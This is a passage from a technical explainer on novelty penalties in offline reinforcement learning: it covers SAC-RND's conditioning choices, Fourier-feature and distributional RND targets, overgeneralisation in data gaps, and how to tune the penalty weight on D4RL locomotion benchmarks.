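The autoencoder penalty of Rezaeifar and colleagues has a more convenient gradient. The penalty is the squared distance between an action and the decoder's reconstruction of it, so if the reconstruction barely changes with the action, the gradient is about twice the difference. If the decoder reconstructs a climb at 2 metres per second as 0.6, the slope is about 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, and descending it moves the action straight towards 0.6. This may explain why their penalty fell smoothly during training while plain RND gave poor agents.

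### Four ways to combine a state and an action

Nikulin and colleagues compared four kinds of conditioning. In the formulas below, W, U and V are weights, c is a constant vector, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

Concatenation joins the state and the action into one long vector and passes it to an ordinary layer, which computes

W_s s + W_a a + c

before its nonlinearity. The two inputs only add up. If a unit computes v + i − 0.5, where v is the delivery robot's speed and i is 0 in the hall and 1 on the ramp, its slope with respect to speed is 1 in both places. The state can shift the speed at which a ReLU unit switches on, but it cannot change the slope of a unit that is already on.

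The other three kinds multiply. Gating computes features of each input separately and uses one set to let the other through:

tanh(W₁a + c₁) ⊙ σ(W₂s + c₂)

where tanh squashes its input to between −1 and 1, and σ squashes it to between 0 and 1. A bilinear layer gives every pair of a state entry and an action entry its own weight. Its output k is

sᵀW_k a + U_k s + V_k a + c_k

with a separate matrix W_k for each output. Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) lets one input rescale and shift features that the network has computed from the other:

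g(s) ⊙ h(a) + m(s)

The vector h(a) holds the features of the action, and g and m are usually linear functions of the state. The roles of state and action can also be reversed. If the unit in the example has scale g = 1 − 3i, the unit's slope with respect to speed is 1 in the hall and −2 on the ramp.

FiLM is closely related to the bilinear layer. If h(a) and g(s) are both linear, each product g_k(s)h_k(a) equals sᵀW_k a, where W_k is a matrix of rank one, the product of a column and a row. FiLM needs far fewer weights than a full bilinear layer. In walker2d the state has 17 entries and the action 6, so a bilinear layer with 256 outputs has 32,256 weights, 26,112 of them in the matrices W_k. A concatenation layer of that size has 6,144. Adding FiLM to an existing layer of 256 units takes 9,216 weights when the state supplies the scale and shift.

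A deep network with concatenation can represent interactions between the two inputs, because later layers can mix them. The choice of conditioning mainly affects which functions a randomly initialised network tends to compute. This matters more for the random target than for an ordinary network, because the target keeps its initial weights.

### Training an actor without a critic

In a full agent, a bad result could come from the critic's errors, from a poor novelty score or from an actor that cannot reduce the penalty. Nikulin and colleagues removed the critic to isolate the last of these. They pretrained RND on the three medium locomotion datasets and then trained an actor to minimise only

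λb(s, a) + τ ln π(a|s)

averaged over recorded states s and the actor's own actions a. The second term is SAC's reward for randomness, with weight τ. They tracked the distance between the actor's actions and the recorded ones, and ran every configuration with three random seeds.

The best policy for this objective assigns each action a probability proportional to exp(−λb(s, a)/τ). This is the reference policy π_b that Rezaeifar and colleagues used to connect the novelty penalty with the KL divergence. If the score is useful and the actor is capable, the experiment therefore becomes imitation learning. The actor is never given the recorded actions directly, but the penalty should lead it to them.

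The randomness term keeps the actor from settling exactly on a recorded action. If the penalty near that action is c times the squared distance and the actor's choices follow a normal distribution, the best variance is τ/(2λc). In the one-climb example c is 1/ℓ² = 25, so λ = 1 and τ = 0.1 give a standard deviation of about 0.045 metres per second. The behaviour policy's own randomness adds to the distance, because even a perfect copy of that policy would not choose the logged action every time. To pass this test, the distance must fall to a low level but need not reach zero.

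The actor reached the recorded actions only when the random target used FiLM conditioning. It failed on the medium datasets when the target used concatenation, gating or a bilinear layer instead. The experiment used no value estimates, so extrapolation error in the critic cannot have caused these failures.

A large distance between the actor's final actions and the data could have two explanations. If those actions have a low penalty, the predictor happens to be accurate on unfamiliar actions, and the penalty is low where it should be high. If their penalty remains high, its gradients are not guiding the actor towards actions with a lower one. Nikulin and colleagues give the second explanation, that a naive choice of conditioning makes it infeasible for the actor to minimise the penalty effectively. More training or a different optimiser might help in the second case but would not correct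 a misleading penalty. Plotting the penalty of the actor's actions next to their distance from the data separates the two cases.

The experiment does not show why the multiplicative alternatives failed too. Gating plausibly failed because tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, so a unit whose input is 3 passes back only about 1 per cent of the gradient. Concatenation may have failed partly because the state has more inputs than the action. If all 23 inputs in walker2d have the same spread and the weights are random, the 6 action inputs account for only about a quarter of the variance in a first-layer unit's input, so the random target varies mostly with the state. Neither explanation applies to the bilinear layer, which multiplies state and action and does not flatten out.

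The test also doesn't measure how well the agent performs, since an actor that copies medium data perfectly earns a medium score. It is useful because it is simple to run and lets a practitioner check a new random target before training any critic. An actor that cannot find the data without a critic is unlikely to stay near it when value estimates pull it elsewhere.

### Gradient fields in a toy problem

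Nikulin and colleagues built a dataset with two-dimensional actions and four states, each with different familiar actions, to see what penalty gradients the actor encounters. With only two action dimensions, they could compute the gradient at points across the whole action space and draw it as a field of arrows. The whole field can't be drawn this way for a robot with six motors.

When the random target used concatenation, the penalty's gradients were noisy, so an actor following them downhill would have trouble reaching the familiar actions for its state. With FiLM, the gradients were smooth and led to the correct minimum for the given state.

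The picture agrees with the critic-free experiment and makes smoother gradients a credible explanation of FiLM's success, but it does not prove that explanation for the robot tasks. The toy problem's four separate states require almost no generalisation between them, whereas a walking robot's log contains hundreds of thousands of slightly different states, and the random target's response to each one matters. The field also shows the gradient that each action receives, while a real actor is a network that uses the same weights for every state, so an update that improves its action in one state can worsen its action in another. Finally, the toy problem does not explain why FiLM's field is smooth, so it cannot predict whether another architecture would do as well.

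### The SAC-RND algorithm

Nikulin and colleagues combined the redesigned penalty with SAC and called the result SAC-RND. SAC-RND trains two critics and needs no ensemble. The algorithm is as follows.

1. Initialise the actor, two critics with a slowly updated copy of each, the predictor f and the random target f̄.
2. Pretrain the predictor. Draw batches of recorded pairs (s, a) and adjust f to reduce ‖f(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖². Keep the running standard deviation of this loss, then freeze f.
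3. Begin the main loop by drawing a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the dataset.
4. Update the actor. Sample an action ã from π in each recorded state s and adjust the actor to increase min(Q₁(s, ã), Q₂(s, ã)) − τ ln π(ã|s) − λb(s, ã), where b is the error divided by the standard deviation from step 2.
5. Update the critics. Sample a next action a′ from π in s′ and move each critic's Q(s, a) towards the label y = r + γ[Q̄(s′, a′) − τ ln π(a′|s′) − λb(s′, a′)], where Q̄ comes from the slowly updated copies.
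6. Move the copies a small step towards the current critics and return to step 3.

In step 4, the actor outputs a mean and a spread, which are combined with a random number to give an action. Because the action is a smooth function of the mean and the spread, the gradient ∇ₐb passes through it into the actor's weights. The predictor and the random target are both frozen, but they must still give b a useful gradient with respect to the action. Step 5 uses only the value of b, so a noisy gradient does less damage there. An agent with a poor random target can therefore lower its labels correctly while its actor keeps choosing the penalised actions, which makes the labels too pessimistic.

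The predictor and the random target are the same size as in the perturbation test, but they now combine their inputs in different ways. The random target applies FiLM at its penultimate layer, before the nonlinearity, and the predictor has a bilinear first layer.

Yang and colleagues' variant uses the same actor and critic losses, with a separate penalty weight for each. In their pseudocode, each critic gets its label from its own copy, whereas standard SAC, as Jeong and colleagues write it, uses the lower of the two copies' estimates for both critics. The two groups' published settings agree on most of the rest: 100 epochs of pretraining, batches of 1,024 transitions, copies that move 0.5 per cent of the way to the critics at each update, and three million updates of the agent. With a million recorded transitions, 100 epochs amount to about 98,000 updates of the predictor, so pretraining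 accounts for a small share of all updates.

The JAX code that Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) released in *sac rnd* takes the penalty weight as an argument and comes with instructions to look up the best value for each dataset in the paper's appendix.

### Conditioning in the predictor

Nikulin and colleagues kept FiLM fixed in the random target and tested the four kinds of conditioning for combining state and action in the predictor. They trained the full agent with each kind on six datasets, using three seeds.

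| Conditioning in the predictor | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| concatenation | 89.6 |
| gating | 67.3 |
| bilinear | 99.9 |
| FiLM | 95.0 |

The table shows that whether the method works at all depends more on the random target than on the predictor. A predictor with plain concatenation still reaches 89.6 if the target uses FiLM, but in the critic-free experiment, concatenation in the target was enough to make the actor fail.

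Some of the differences are too small to be reliable with three seeds. In published results for SAC-RND over ten seeds, the standard deviation on several hopper and walker2d datasets is around 10 points. If that held for all six datasets, the difference between two averages in the table would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. The bilinear predictor's lead of 4.9 points over FiLM is about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. Its lead of 10.3 points over concatenation is about three standard errors, and gating is clearly worse than the rest.

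A predictor that combines the inputs in exactly the target's way can reproduce the target so easily that it also matches it on actions missing from the log. For example, if we ignore the shift, one output of the random target might be g(s)h(v), where v is the speed. The log contains the hall at 0.4 metres per second (output 2), the hall at 1 (output 6) and the ramp at 0.4 (output 1). A predictor of the same form that fits these three values must give 1 × 6/2 = 3 for the ramp at 1 metre per second, which is also the target's value. The score for an unrecorded and dangerous climb would then be zero. A network with 256 units and a shift for each has far more freedom, so this example shows only how the penalty could fail, not how likely that is. Testing with shuffled actions, which the repeated perturbation test left out, would reveal the problem.

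Nikulin and colleagues also ran an ablation on the depth of conditioning, the layer at which the network combines state and action. The final algorithm combines them late in the random target and early in the predictor. If the target combines them only at the penultimate layer, the earlier layers compute features from one input alone, and conditioning only rescales and shifts those features. If it combines them at the first layer, all later layers process the mixture, so the effect of changing the action can vary between states in more complicated ways. Late conditioning therefore gives the target a simpler dependence on the action, which is consistent with the smooth field in the toy problem. Early conditioning leaves the predictor three more layers to learn how the target responds to each combination of state and action.

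### Which network contains the FiLM layer

Later papers describe this design incorrectly or incompletely, which makes it harder to reproduce. In SAC-RND, the random target has the FiLM layer and the predictor has the bilinear layer. The original paper's abstract attributes the problem to the conditioning of the prior (the random target) and proposes FiLM as the remedy. Jeong and colleagues mistakenly write that SAC-RND conditions the predictor with FiLM-style modulation and that the random target is unconditional in all such variants. Their summary of architectures accordingly lists an ordinary network as the target for gating, bilinear and FiLM conditioning. Yang and colleagues give the correct depths for both layers but do not say which network contains which.

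The error affects how far Jeong and colleagues' own comparison applies to SAC-RND. They mapped the RND error for two-dimensional datasets, such as a spiral and a ring with a gap, with each kind of conditioning in the predictor. Gating gave smooth variation that mostly followed the axes and adapted poorly to curves. The bilinear layer gave sharp distortions that depended on direction. FiLM gave smoother maps that followed the data more closely.

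These maps do not separate state from action, because the network conditions each point on itself. They can show whether a score is low around the data, but not whether an actor in a given state would find a familiar action. The predictors also differ in size. The gating predictor has 2,368 trainable weights and is trained to copy a random target with 6,432, while the FiLM predictor has 6,816. Some of gating's poor results may therefore come from its size. The bilinear predictor's sharp distortions also do not match the six-dataset comparison, where that predictor had the highest average with a FiLM target.

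The mistake does not affect the benchmark scores that Jeong and colleagues list for SAC-RND, which they copied from earlier papers. But anyone who built the algorithm from their description would get a FiLM predictor and a random target that simply concatenates state and action. In the critic-free experiment, the actor never returned to the data with that kind of target.

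## When the error is low where there is no data

If the penalty is low far from the data, even an actor that follows the penalty's slope perfectly will end up in the wrong place. The penalty can be low there because the RND error is low wherever the predictor matches the random target, and a network can match a function at inputs it never trained on. Researchers call this failure overgeneralisation.

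### A ring with an empty middle

Jeong and colleagues tested RND on a ring of points, and the error in the ring's empty middle was about as low as it was next to the data.

The error can be low in the middle of a circle of data because data surround it. Suppose the random target is a linear function, c + ux + vy, and the circle is centred on the origin. The target's values at any two opposite points on the circle average to c, which is also its value at the centre. A predictor that averages the surrounding values therefore has no error there, although the nearest data point is a full radius away. A random network is not linear, but a smooth one is nearly linear over a short distance.

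Robot data can have the same shape. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains trips that pass a pillar on the left (steering −1) and on the right (steering +1), while steering 0 leads into the pillar. If the random target changes smoothly with steering, its value at 0 is close to the average of its values at −1 and +1, and the collision gets a low novelty score. With six action dimensions, as in walker2d, the perturbation test could easily miss such a gap, because few random actions would land in it.

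### The two-kernel formula

Jeong and colleagues derived a formula for the score that explains the low error in the middle. They model the random target as a random function with covariance k, so k(x, x′) measures how closely its values at two inputs vary together. They treat the predictor as infinitely wide, which makes its output at an input x a weighted sum of the target's values at the recorded inputs X. The weights form a row A, which depends on the predictor's neural tangent kernel Θ:

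A = Θ(x, X) [Θ(X, X) + δI]⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and δ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The prediction error for one output is f̄(x) − A f̄(X), and its variance is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − 2A k(X, x) + A K Aᵀ

where K = k(X, X) holds the target's covariances among the recorded inputs. The RND score, averaged over outputs, approaches σ²(x) as the number of outputs grows.

The term k(x, x) is the target's variance at x, which would be the whole error if the predictor always guessed zero. The term 2A k(X, x) lowers the error when the target's value at x varies with the recorded values the predictor relies on. The term A K Aᵀ is the variance of the guess, and it raises the error when the guess is only weakly related to the target's value. A depends on the predictor and k depends on the random target, so the error depends on both networks.

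With a single recorded climb at 0.4 metres per second, and a target of variance 1, the formula becomes

σ² = 1 − 2Ak + A²

where k is the target's correlation between the recorded speed and the new one. Suppose the predictor's kernel is Gaussian with a length-scale of 3.2, so that it extrapolates over a wide range of speeds. For the dangerous climb at 2 metres per second, the distance d is 1.6 and A is 0.8825. If the random target has the same length-scale, k is also 0.8825 and

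σ² = 1 − 2(0.8825)(0.8825) + 0.8825² = 0.22

If the target has a length-scale of 0.8, k drops to 0.1353 and

σ² = 1 − 2(0.8825)(0.1353) + 0.8825² = 1.54

The predictor extrapolates in the same way in both cases, but the faster-varying target has moved away from its predictions. The score exceeds 1 because a large wrong prediction has a higher error than a prediction of zero.

| Speed | Predictor's weight A | Score, target length-scale 3.2 | Score, target length-scale 0.8 |
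|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 1.54 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1.37 |

The larger score in the last column is easier to detect, but it also has a drawback. It peaks at about 2.35 metres per second and then declines towards 1, because the predictor gradually stops extrapolating and its output shrinks to zero. An actor that starts beyond the peak would reduce its penalty by going faster instead of returning to the data.

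The pillar example has two recorded actions, steering −1 and steering 1. Steering 0 and steering 2 are equally far from the nearest one. If both networks have a length-scale of 2 in units of steering, the formula gives a score of 0.03 for steering 0 and 0.15 for steering 2, because steering 0 lies between the two recorded actions. If the target's length-scale is 0.5 and the predictor's is still 2, the scores are 1.31 and 1.99.

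When the two kernels agree, a score of 0.03 is the smallest average error that any predictor could achieve, so a function as smooth as the random target is predictable at steering 0. But the consequences of steering are not that smooth. The RND networks are never trained on those consequences, so whoever designs the random target has to decide how quickly the consequences might change.

The formula describes an idealised predictor that starts from zero everywhere. Zanger and colleagues also accounted for the predictor's random start, which doubles the error when the kernels agree. Jeong and colleagues compared the formula with scores from a finite number of outputs, using 150 points arranged in two interlocking half-circles, and found a correlation of 0.65 with 4 outputs, 0.97 with 64 and 0.993 with 256. As they define them, however, these scores also assume the infinite-width predictor,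 so the agreement shows how many outputs are enough but is weaker evidence of how a trained network extrapolates.

### Evidence from ensembles and random priors

If the RND error matches an ensemble's variance, ensembles should also have low variance in some places where there is no data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) shows that they do on a small regression problem. It compares an ensemble of ten networks with two models that add a fixed random function to a trainable network. Training makes the trainable network cancel the fixed function on the data, much as an RND predictor copies its target, and whatever remains elsewhere is the uncertainty.

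Both the ensemble and the model with a random ReLU network as its fixed function lost their uncertainty between clusters of training points. The random network was almost linear over the whole input range, as in the ring example. The remaining model used a fixed function made of random waves with an adjustable length-scale, and its uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

This is independent support, since Diaz-Bone and colleagues work on exploration and do not use RND. But they drew the true function in the regression problem from a Gaussian process, the same family that the random waves approximate, which favours the waves.

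### A random target made of waves

Jeong and colleagues repair RND by replacing the random network with random Fourier features. Output j of the new target is

f̄ⱼ(x) = √2 cos(ωⱼ · x + cⱼ)

The vector ωⱼ sets the direction and frequency of a wave, and cⱼ shifts it. Each entry of ωⱼ is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ, cⱼ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π, and both then stay fixed. The target varies more quickly when the length-scale ℓ is smaller. The paper calls ℓ the bandwidth and writes it as α.

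The correlation between two inputs follows from a school identity. The product of the target's values at x and x′ is

2 cos(ωⱼ · x + cⱼ) cos(ωⱼ · x′ + cⱼ) = cos(ωⱼ · (x − x′)) + cos(ωⱼ · (x + x′) + 2cⱼ)

Averaging over the random shift cⱼ removes the last term. Averaging the other one over ωⱼ gives

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

which is the Gaussian kernel from the examples. A random network also has a covariance, but its architecture and initial weights determine it in a way that is hard to adjust. Here a single number does the job, and the predictor remains an ordinary network.

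The argument for varying the target faster rests on how the predictor learns. The target's values on the dataset split into patterns, the eigenvectors of Θ(X, X), and the predictor learns some of them much more easily than others. The error left in pattern i is proportional to

(δ / (θᵢ + δ))² qᵢ

where θᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue and qᵢ is the target's variance in that pattern. With δ = 0.1, a pattern with θᵢ = 10 keeps about 0.01 per cent of its variance as error, while one with θᵢ = 0.01 keeps 83 per cent. A random target with the predictor's own architecture probably concentrates its variance in the easy patterns, so almost nothing remains. A smaller ℓ moves variance into the hard ones.

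The calculation covers only the error on the recorded inputs, where a penalty should be low. Jeong and colleagues argue that the same structure governs the error elsewhere, but they prove it only for the data. The calculation also implies that if the ripples are too fine for the predictor to fit, the recorded actions keep a high score too, as they would with a predictor that is too small. In Jeong and colleagues' maps of two-dimensional data, a small ℓ gave a tight but noisy region of low error around the data, and a large ℓ blurred the boundary.

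The shape of the kernel seems to matter less. The Gaussian and three other kernels that also decline with distance produced maps that were hard to tell apart. Anyone copying the settings should check the formula, because the Gaussian in this comparison has a 4 in the denominator instead of a 2, which is equivalent to a bandwidth 1.41 times larger.

### Choosing the bandwidth

A bandwidth is meaningful only relative to the scale of the data. Jeong and colleagues standardise each entry of the state and action, join the two into one vector, and compute the median distance r between pairs of recorded vectors. They try r/2, r/3 and r/5 as values of ℓ.

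A test on 17 locomotion datasets compared the rule's task scores with those of the best bandwidth from a grid search. The r/2 candidate was comparable to the best on 10 datasets, r/2 or r/3 did so on 14, and at least one of the three candidates did so on all 17. The rule shortens the search, but choosing among the candidates still requires a trained agent and a simulator.

The candidates can be estimated for walker2d, which has 17 state entries and 6 action entries. The squared difference between two standardised entries averages 2, so the typical distance over all 23 entries is about √46 ≈ 6.8. The last column below gives the correlation between the random target's outputs for a recorded pair and for the same pair with each of its six action entries changed by one standard deviation.

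| Bandwidth | Correlation at the median distance | Value for walker2d | Correlation after changing the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/2 | 0.14 | 3.4 | 0.77 |
| r/3 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.56 |
| r/5 | 0.000004 | 1.4 | 0.20 |

The values are close to the bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3 in the grid search, which suggests that the rule and the search agree. But in the last column, the widest candidate responds weakly to large changes in the action. The state contributes most of the distance between recorded vectors, whereas an actor varies only the action. A separate, smaller bandwidth for the action entries would be a natural remedy, but Jeong and colleagues do not report trying one.

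### Noise that looks like novelty

RND avoids rewarding unpredictable outcomes because its labels are fixed functions of the input. However, noise in the input still makes the labels vary at random, and a small bandwidth makes this worse.

Suppose each observation consists of the relevant state z and q irrelevant readings, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Jeong and colleagues calculate the average correlation of the random target between two observations of the same z:

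(1 + 2σ²/ℓ²)^(−q/2)

If the delivery robot has four useless sensors with σ = 1, the correlation between two visits to the same spot at the foot of the ramp is 0.67 for a bandwidth of 3, 0.44 for 2 and 0.11 for 1. At the smallest bandwidth, the two visits look almost unrelated.

If sensor noise makes familiar combinations of state and action look new, an offline policy would become too cautious. Suppose a robot in the same situation climbed at 0.2 metres per second on one visit and at 0.5 on another, with different sensor noise each time. The predictor learns both pairs exactly as recorded. When the actor considers 0.5 with the sensor reading from the first visit, the combination looks new and is penalised. The actor therefore learns to imitate the action logged for that exact reading, even though the data contain a better one for the same situation.

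Raising the bandwidth suppresses the noise but also hides differences that matter. Jeong and colleagues suggest using a large bandwidth for the irrelevant readings and a small one for the rest, but this requires knowing which readings are irrelevant. They propose identifying them through repeated observations, controlled changes to the input or learned representations, and leave this for later work.

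### Copying many random targets

Distributional RND, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses N random target networks instead of one, with N set to ten in offline learning. Each time a state-action pair comes up in training, the algorithm picks one of the targets and uses its output as the label. Because the label keeps changing, the best the predictor can do after n visits is to output the average of the n labels it has seen.

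That average contains information about n. After many visits it is close to the mean of the N targets, whereas after a few it can be far away. For one output, let μ be the mean of the targets' values and B₂ the mean of their squares. The count estimate is

y = (f² − μ²) / (B₂ − μ²)

where f is the predictor's output. The denominator is the variance of a single label. The average of n independent labels has a variance n times smaller, so f² equals μ² + (B₂ − μ²)/n on average, and y equals 1/n on average. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

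Suppose two random targets give 1 and 3 for some state-action pair. Their mean is μ = 2 and their mean square is B₂ = (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so y = f² − 4. After four visits, y depends on how many of the four labels were 3.

| Labels equal to 3 | Probability | Average label f | Estimate y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 1.5 | −1.75 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 3 | 5 |

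The average is (−3 − 7 + 0 + 9 + 5)/16 = 0.25, which equals the quantity being estimated. But no single outcome is near 0.25, and the standard deviation is 2.0, eight times as large. In 6 of the 16 cases the estimate is zero, the value for a pair seen infinitely often.

Yang and colleagues point out that the variance of the estimate vanishes as visits accumulate. (One coefficient in their published variance should be −4n² instead of −5n², but the conclusion still holds.) However, the quantity being estimated vanishes faster. In this example the standard deviation is about 4/√n, so after 100 visits it is 0.4, while the true value is 0.01. Using more outputs and more random targets reduces the standard deviation a great deal. If 32 outputs behave independently and ten targets have values spread around zero, averaging y over the outputs gives a standard deviation of about 0.08 at four visits.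 At 100 visits it is about 0.011, still as large as the true value.

The full score combines the count estimate with the distance between the predictor and the mean of the targets:

b = w‖f − μ‖² + (1 − w)√y

with w = 0.9. (Yang and colleagues write w as α.) The square root turns 1/n into the 1/√n of count-based exploration. During training the distance term shrinks until it is about a hundred times smaller than the count term, which then dominates the score on familiar pairs despite its small weight.

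### Negative counts

The square root fails whenever y is negative, which happens in 5 of the 16 cases in the example. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this. ADIN Lab's *Source code for objectrl.models.drnd* (2025), an independent implementation, takes the absolute value of the numerator and clips the ratio to between 0.001 and 1 before taking the root. According to a comment in the code, the clipping is an undocumented feature of the original code, which sometimes takes the root before averaging over outputs and sometimes after.

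These steps make the estimate biased, although the proof shows that it is unbiased without them. In the example, −3, −1.75, 2.25 and 5 all become 1, and 0 becomes 0.001. The average square root is then 0.64, while the ideal is 1/√4 = 0.5. Clipping also makes the count term flat for outputs outside the limits, so only the distance term has a slope there.

The ADIN Lab code also turns off gradient tracking inside the function that computes the score, even when the actor's loss calls it. The penalty therefore changes the value of that loss but not the actor's update, so it affects training only through the critic's labels. Anyone starting from this code would need to restore the gradient.

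### Counting does not fill the gap

Distributional RND helps to rank recorded pairs by frequency, which plain RND does poorly. On toy data, its average divergence from the ideal 1/√n bonus was half of RND's (0.048 against 0.095), with a spread of about 0.04 for each method. If those spreads are standard deviations and the results are independent and roughly normal, RND would come closer to the ideal on about one dataset in five.

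Yang and colleagues also made a dataset with 100 types of input in which type i occurred i times. Each type had its own input entry, so all types were equally far apart. The new score followed the counts more closely than RND's did. This test usefully separates counting from generalisation, but it contains no gaps between data points. The ideal bonus 1/√n also has no finite value at n = 0, so neither test shows how the method scores actions missing from the data.

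The weak spot will probably remain. The average of N independent random functions with covariance k has covariance k/N, which has the same shape and length-scale as k. If the predictor can predict one smooth target at the pillar, it can predict the mean of ten. The distance term is then close to zero, and so is the count term, because f² ≈ μ². The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only pairs in the predictor's training data.

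Jeong and colleagues' maps are consistent with this. They ran distributional RND with ten targets on four artificial datasets. The count term separated clusters of different density more sharply, but it did not reliably identify the hole in a ring or the space between the arms of a spiral. Because they were testing a rival to their own method with a single group of settings, this failure is weaker evidence than the covariance argument it supports.

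### Detection and task scores

| | Fourier-feature target | Distributional RND |
|---|---|---|
| Change to RND | waves of a chosen bandwidth replace the random network | several random targets, and a score that includes a count estimate |
| Problem it addresses | low scores in gaps between data | poor ranking of recorded pairs by frequency |
| New settings | bandwidth | number of targets and mixing weight |
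| Parameters in a small comparison | 8,704 | 70,752 |
| Evidence on detection | error maps of two-dimensional data | divergence from 1/√n and the test with 100 types |

Plain RND has 17,024 parameters in the same comparison, so the waves halve the total. Jeong and colleagues gave distributional RND 32 outputs and the other two methods 64. With 64, distributional RND would have 93,632 parameters. Most of those stay fixed during training, and Yang and colleagues measured no slowdown as they added targets. The actor's gradient has to pass through every random target, but a graphics processor can handle ten small networks in parallel.

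Both repairs raise the average D4RL locomotion score above that of SAC-RND, but a higher task score does not necessarily mean better detection. The parts of distributional RND show that task score and detection quality can differ greatly. Yang and colleagues trained agents with each part alone on the three medium datasets and separately measured each part's divergence from 1/√n.

| Penalty | Divergence from 1/√n | Average task score |
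|---|---|---|
| distance term only | 0.070 | 84.0 |
| count term only | 0.040 | 39.8 |
| both (w = 0.9) | 0.052 | 87.2 |

The count term matches the ideal bonus best but makes by far the worst penalty. On walker2d-medium, the agent that used it alone scored zero, probably because a penalty has to be high for actions outside the data, where the count estimate is meaningless. Agreement with counts is therefore a poor way to choose a penalty.

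The gain from Fourier features has a rival explanation too. Jeong and colleagues feed the target a plain concatenation of state and action, the arrangement that failed in Nikulin and colleagues' critic-free experiment when the target was a random network. With waves, the slope of output j with respect to the action is

−√2 sin(ωⱼ · x + cⱼ) ωⱼᵃ

where ωⱼᵃ is the part of ωⱼ that multiplies the action. A change of state shifts the wave and can reverse this slope, which a ReLU unit with concatenated inputs cannot do. The slope is also smooth and bounded. The agent may score higher because its actor finds the data more easily, with no improvement in detection at all. Jeong and colleagues also tuned the bandwidth and the penalty weight for each dataset and took the logarithm of one plus the error, so several things differ from the original SAC-RND.

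Neither group repeated the perturbation test on robot data. Scoring the same recorded, shuffled and noisy actions with all three methods would show how well each detects unfamiliar actions, separately from the rest of the agent. To test for overgeneralisation, one could also score the midpoints between different actions recorded in nearly identical states. A low score there is not always an error, because some midpoints are harmless, such as one between two safe climbing speeds. But if midpoints regularly score as low as recorded actions while noise of the same size scores high, the predictor is generalising across gaps in the data, and a smaller bandwidth is worth trying.

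## Setting the penalty's strength and judging benchmark results

The penalty weight λ converts novelty into lost value, so its best setting depends on the units of both. In the delivery example, the critic gives the untried fast climb a value of 4 and the best recorded climb a value of 1. If their novelty scores are 1 and 0, the penalty reverses their order once λ exceeds 3. This threshold changes with the units even when the robot and the ramp stay the same. If the log stated the same rewards in hundredths, λ would have to exceed 300. If instead the random target's outputs were twice as large, the fast climb's novelty score would be 4, and λ would only have to exceed 0.75.

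### Reward and penalty on comparable scales

Rezaeifar and colleagues rescaled each task's rewards to between 0 and 1. An offline learner can do this because its dataset contains every reward it will use, whereas an online learner may not know the range in advance. Their penalty needs no rescaling because the autoencoder's error is a squared distance between actions. With rewards and penalty both on a stable scale, one pair of weights worked for all their locomotion datasets.

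Rescaling also shifts the rewards if the lowest one is not already 0. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of an endless run, or 100c when the discount factor γ is 0.99. It adds less to the value of a run that ends early, so in tasks where a fall ends the run, the shift changes how much staying upright is worth.

Nikulin and colleagues normalized the penalty by dividing the RND error by the running standard deviation of the pretraining loss. Doubling the random target's outputs multiplies both numbers by four, so the ratio stays the same. The division does not adjust for the size of the rewards. Nikulin and colleagues list sensitivity to the reward scale among the method's limitations and conclude that each problem needs its own search for λ.

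The penalty weight λ does not transfer reliably between algorithms either. Yang and colleagues train their predictor on the locomotion tasks with a learning rate of 0.000001, whereas Nikulin and colleagues use 0.001 for all their networks. A predictor trained at the lower rate probably fits the data less closely in the same number of epochs, so the same λ can produce a different degree of caution.

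### How much the best weight varies

Even after the division, the best weight for SAC-RND differs by a factor of 250 across the locomotion datasets. Nikulin and colleagues tried eleven weights on each dataset and kept the best.

| Dataset | halfcheetah | hopper | walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| medium | 0.3 | 25 | 8 |
| medium-replay | 0.1 | 8 | 8 |
| medium-expert | 0.1 | 15 | 25 |
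| expert | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| full-replay | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Halfcheetah usually needs a much weaker penalty than hopper and walker2d. This fits the results of unmodified SAC, which averages 33 on the halfcheetah datasets, 10 on hopper and 5 on walker2d. A plausible reason is that a halfcheetah run continues after a stumble, whereas a fall ends the run for the other two robots.

Data quality does not predict the tuned penalty weight. The weight is higher for expert data than for medium data on halfcheetah, but lower on hopper and walker2d. Four of the 18 values lie at the edge of the range that Nikulin and colleagues searched: 25 on hopper-medium and walker2d-medium-expert, 6 on halfcheetah-expert and 1 on walker2d-random. The true optimum for these datasets may lie outside that range.

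On AntMaze, SAC-RND's actor needs a penalty weight 10 to 500 times the critic's. Nikulin and colleagues tried three weights for the actor and three for the critic. The actor-to-critic ratio for distributional RND was between 50 and 5,000.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much performance drops when a weight is slightly wrong. They varied one weight at a time around their chosen setting and ran five seeds for each value. The table shows three of their six datasets.

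| Dataset | Weight varied | Values tried | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | critic | 10, 15, 20 | 95.9, 98.5, 96.1 |
| hopper-medium | actor | 10, 15, 20 | 98.7, 98.5, 94.65 |
| walker2d-full-replay | critic | 1, 3, 5 | 61.3, 109.6, 109.4 |
| walker2d-full-replay | actor | 1, 3, 5 | 107.2, 109.6, 109.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | critic | 15, 20, 25 | 93.9, 109.6, 85.2 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | actor | 10, 15, 20 | 100.5, 109.6, 110.3 |

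On walker2d, the critic's weight matters much more than the actor's, plausibly because the critic's penalties add up over many steps. On walker2d-medium-expert, changing the critic's weight by a quarter in either direction lowered the score by 16 to 24 points. On the other three datasets, changing either weight lowered the score by at most 6 points.

### Choosing the weight by testing policies

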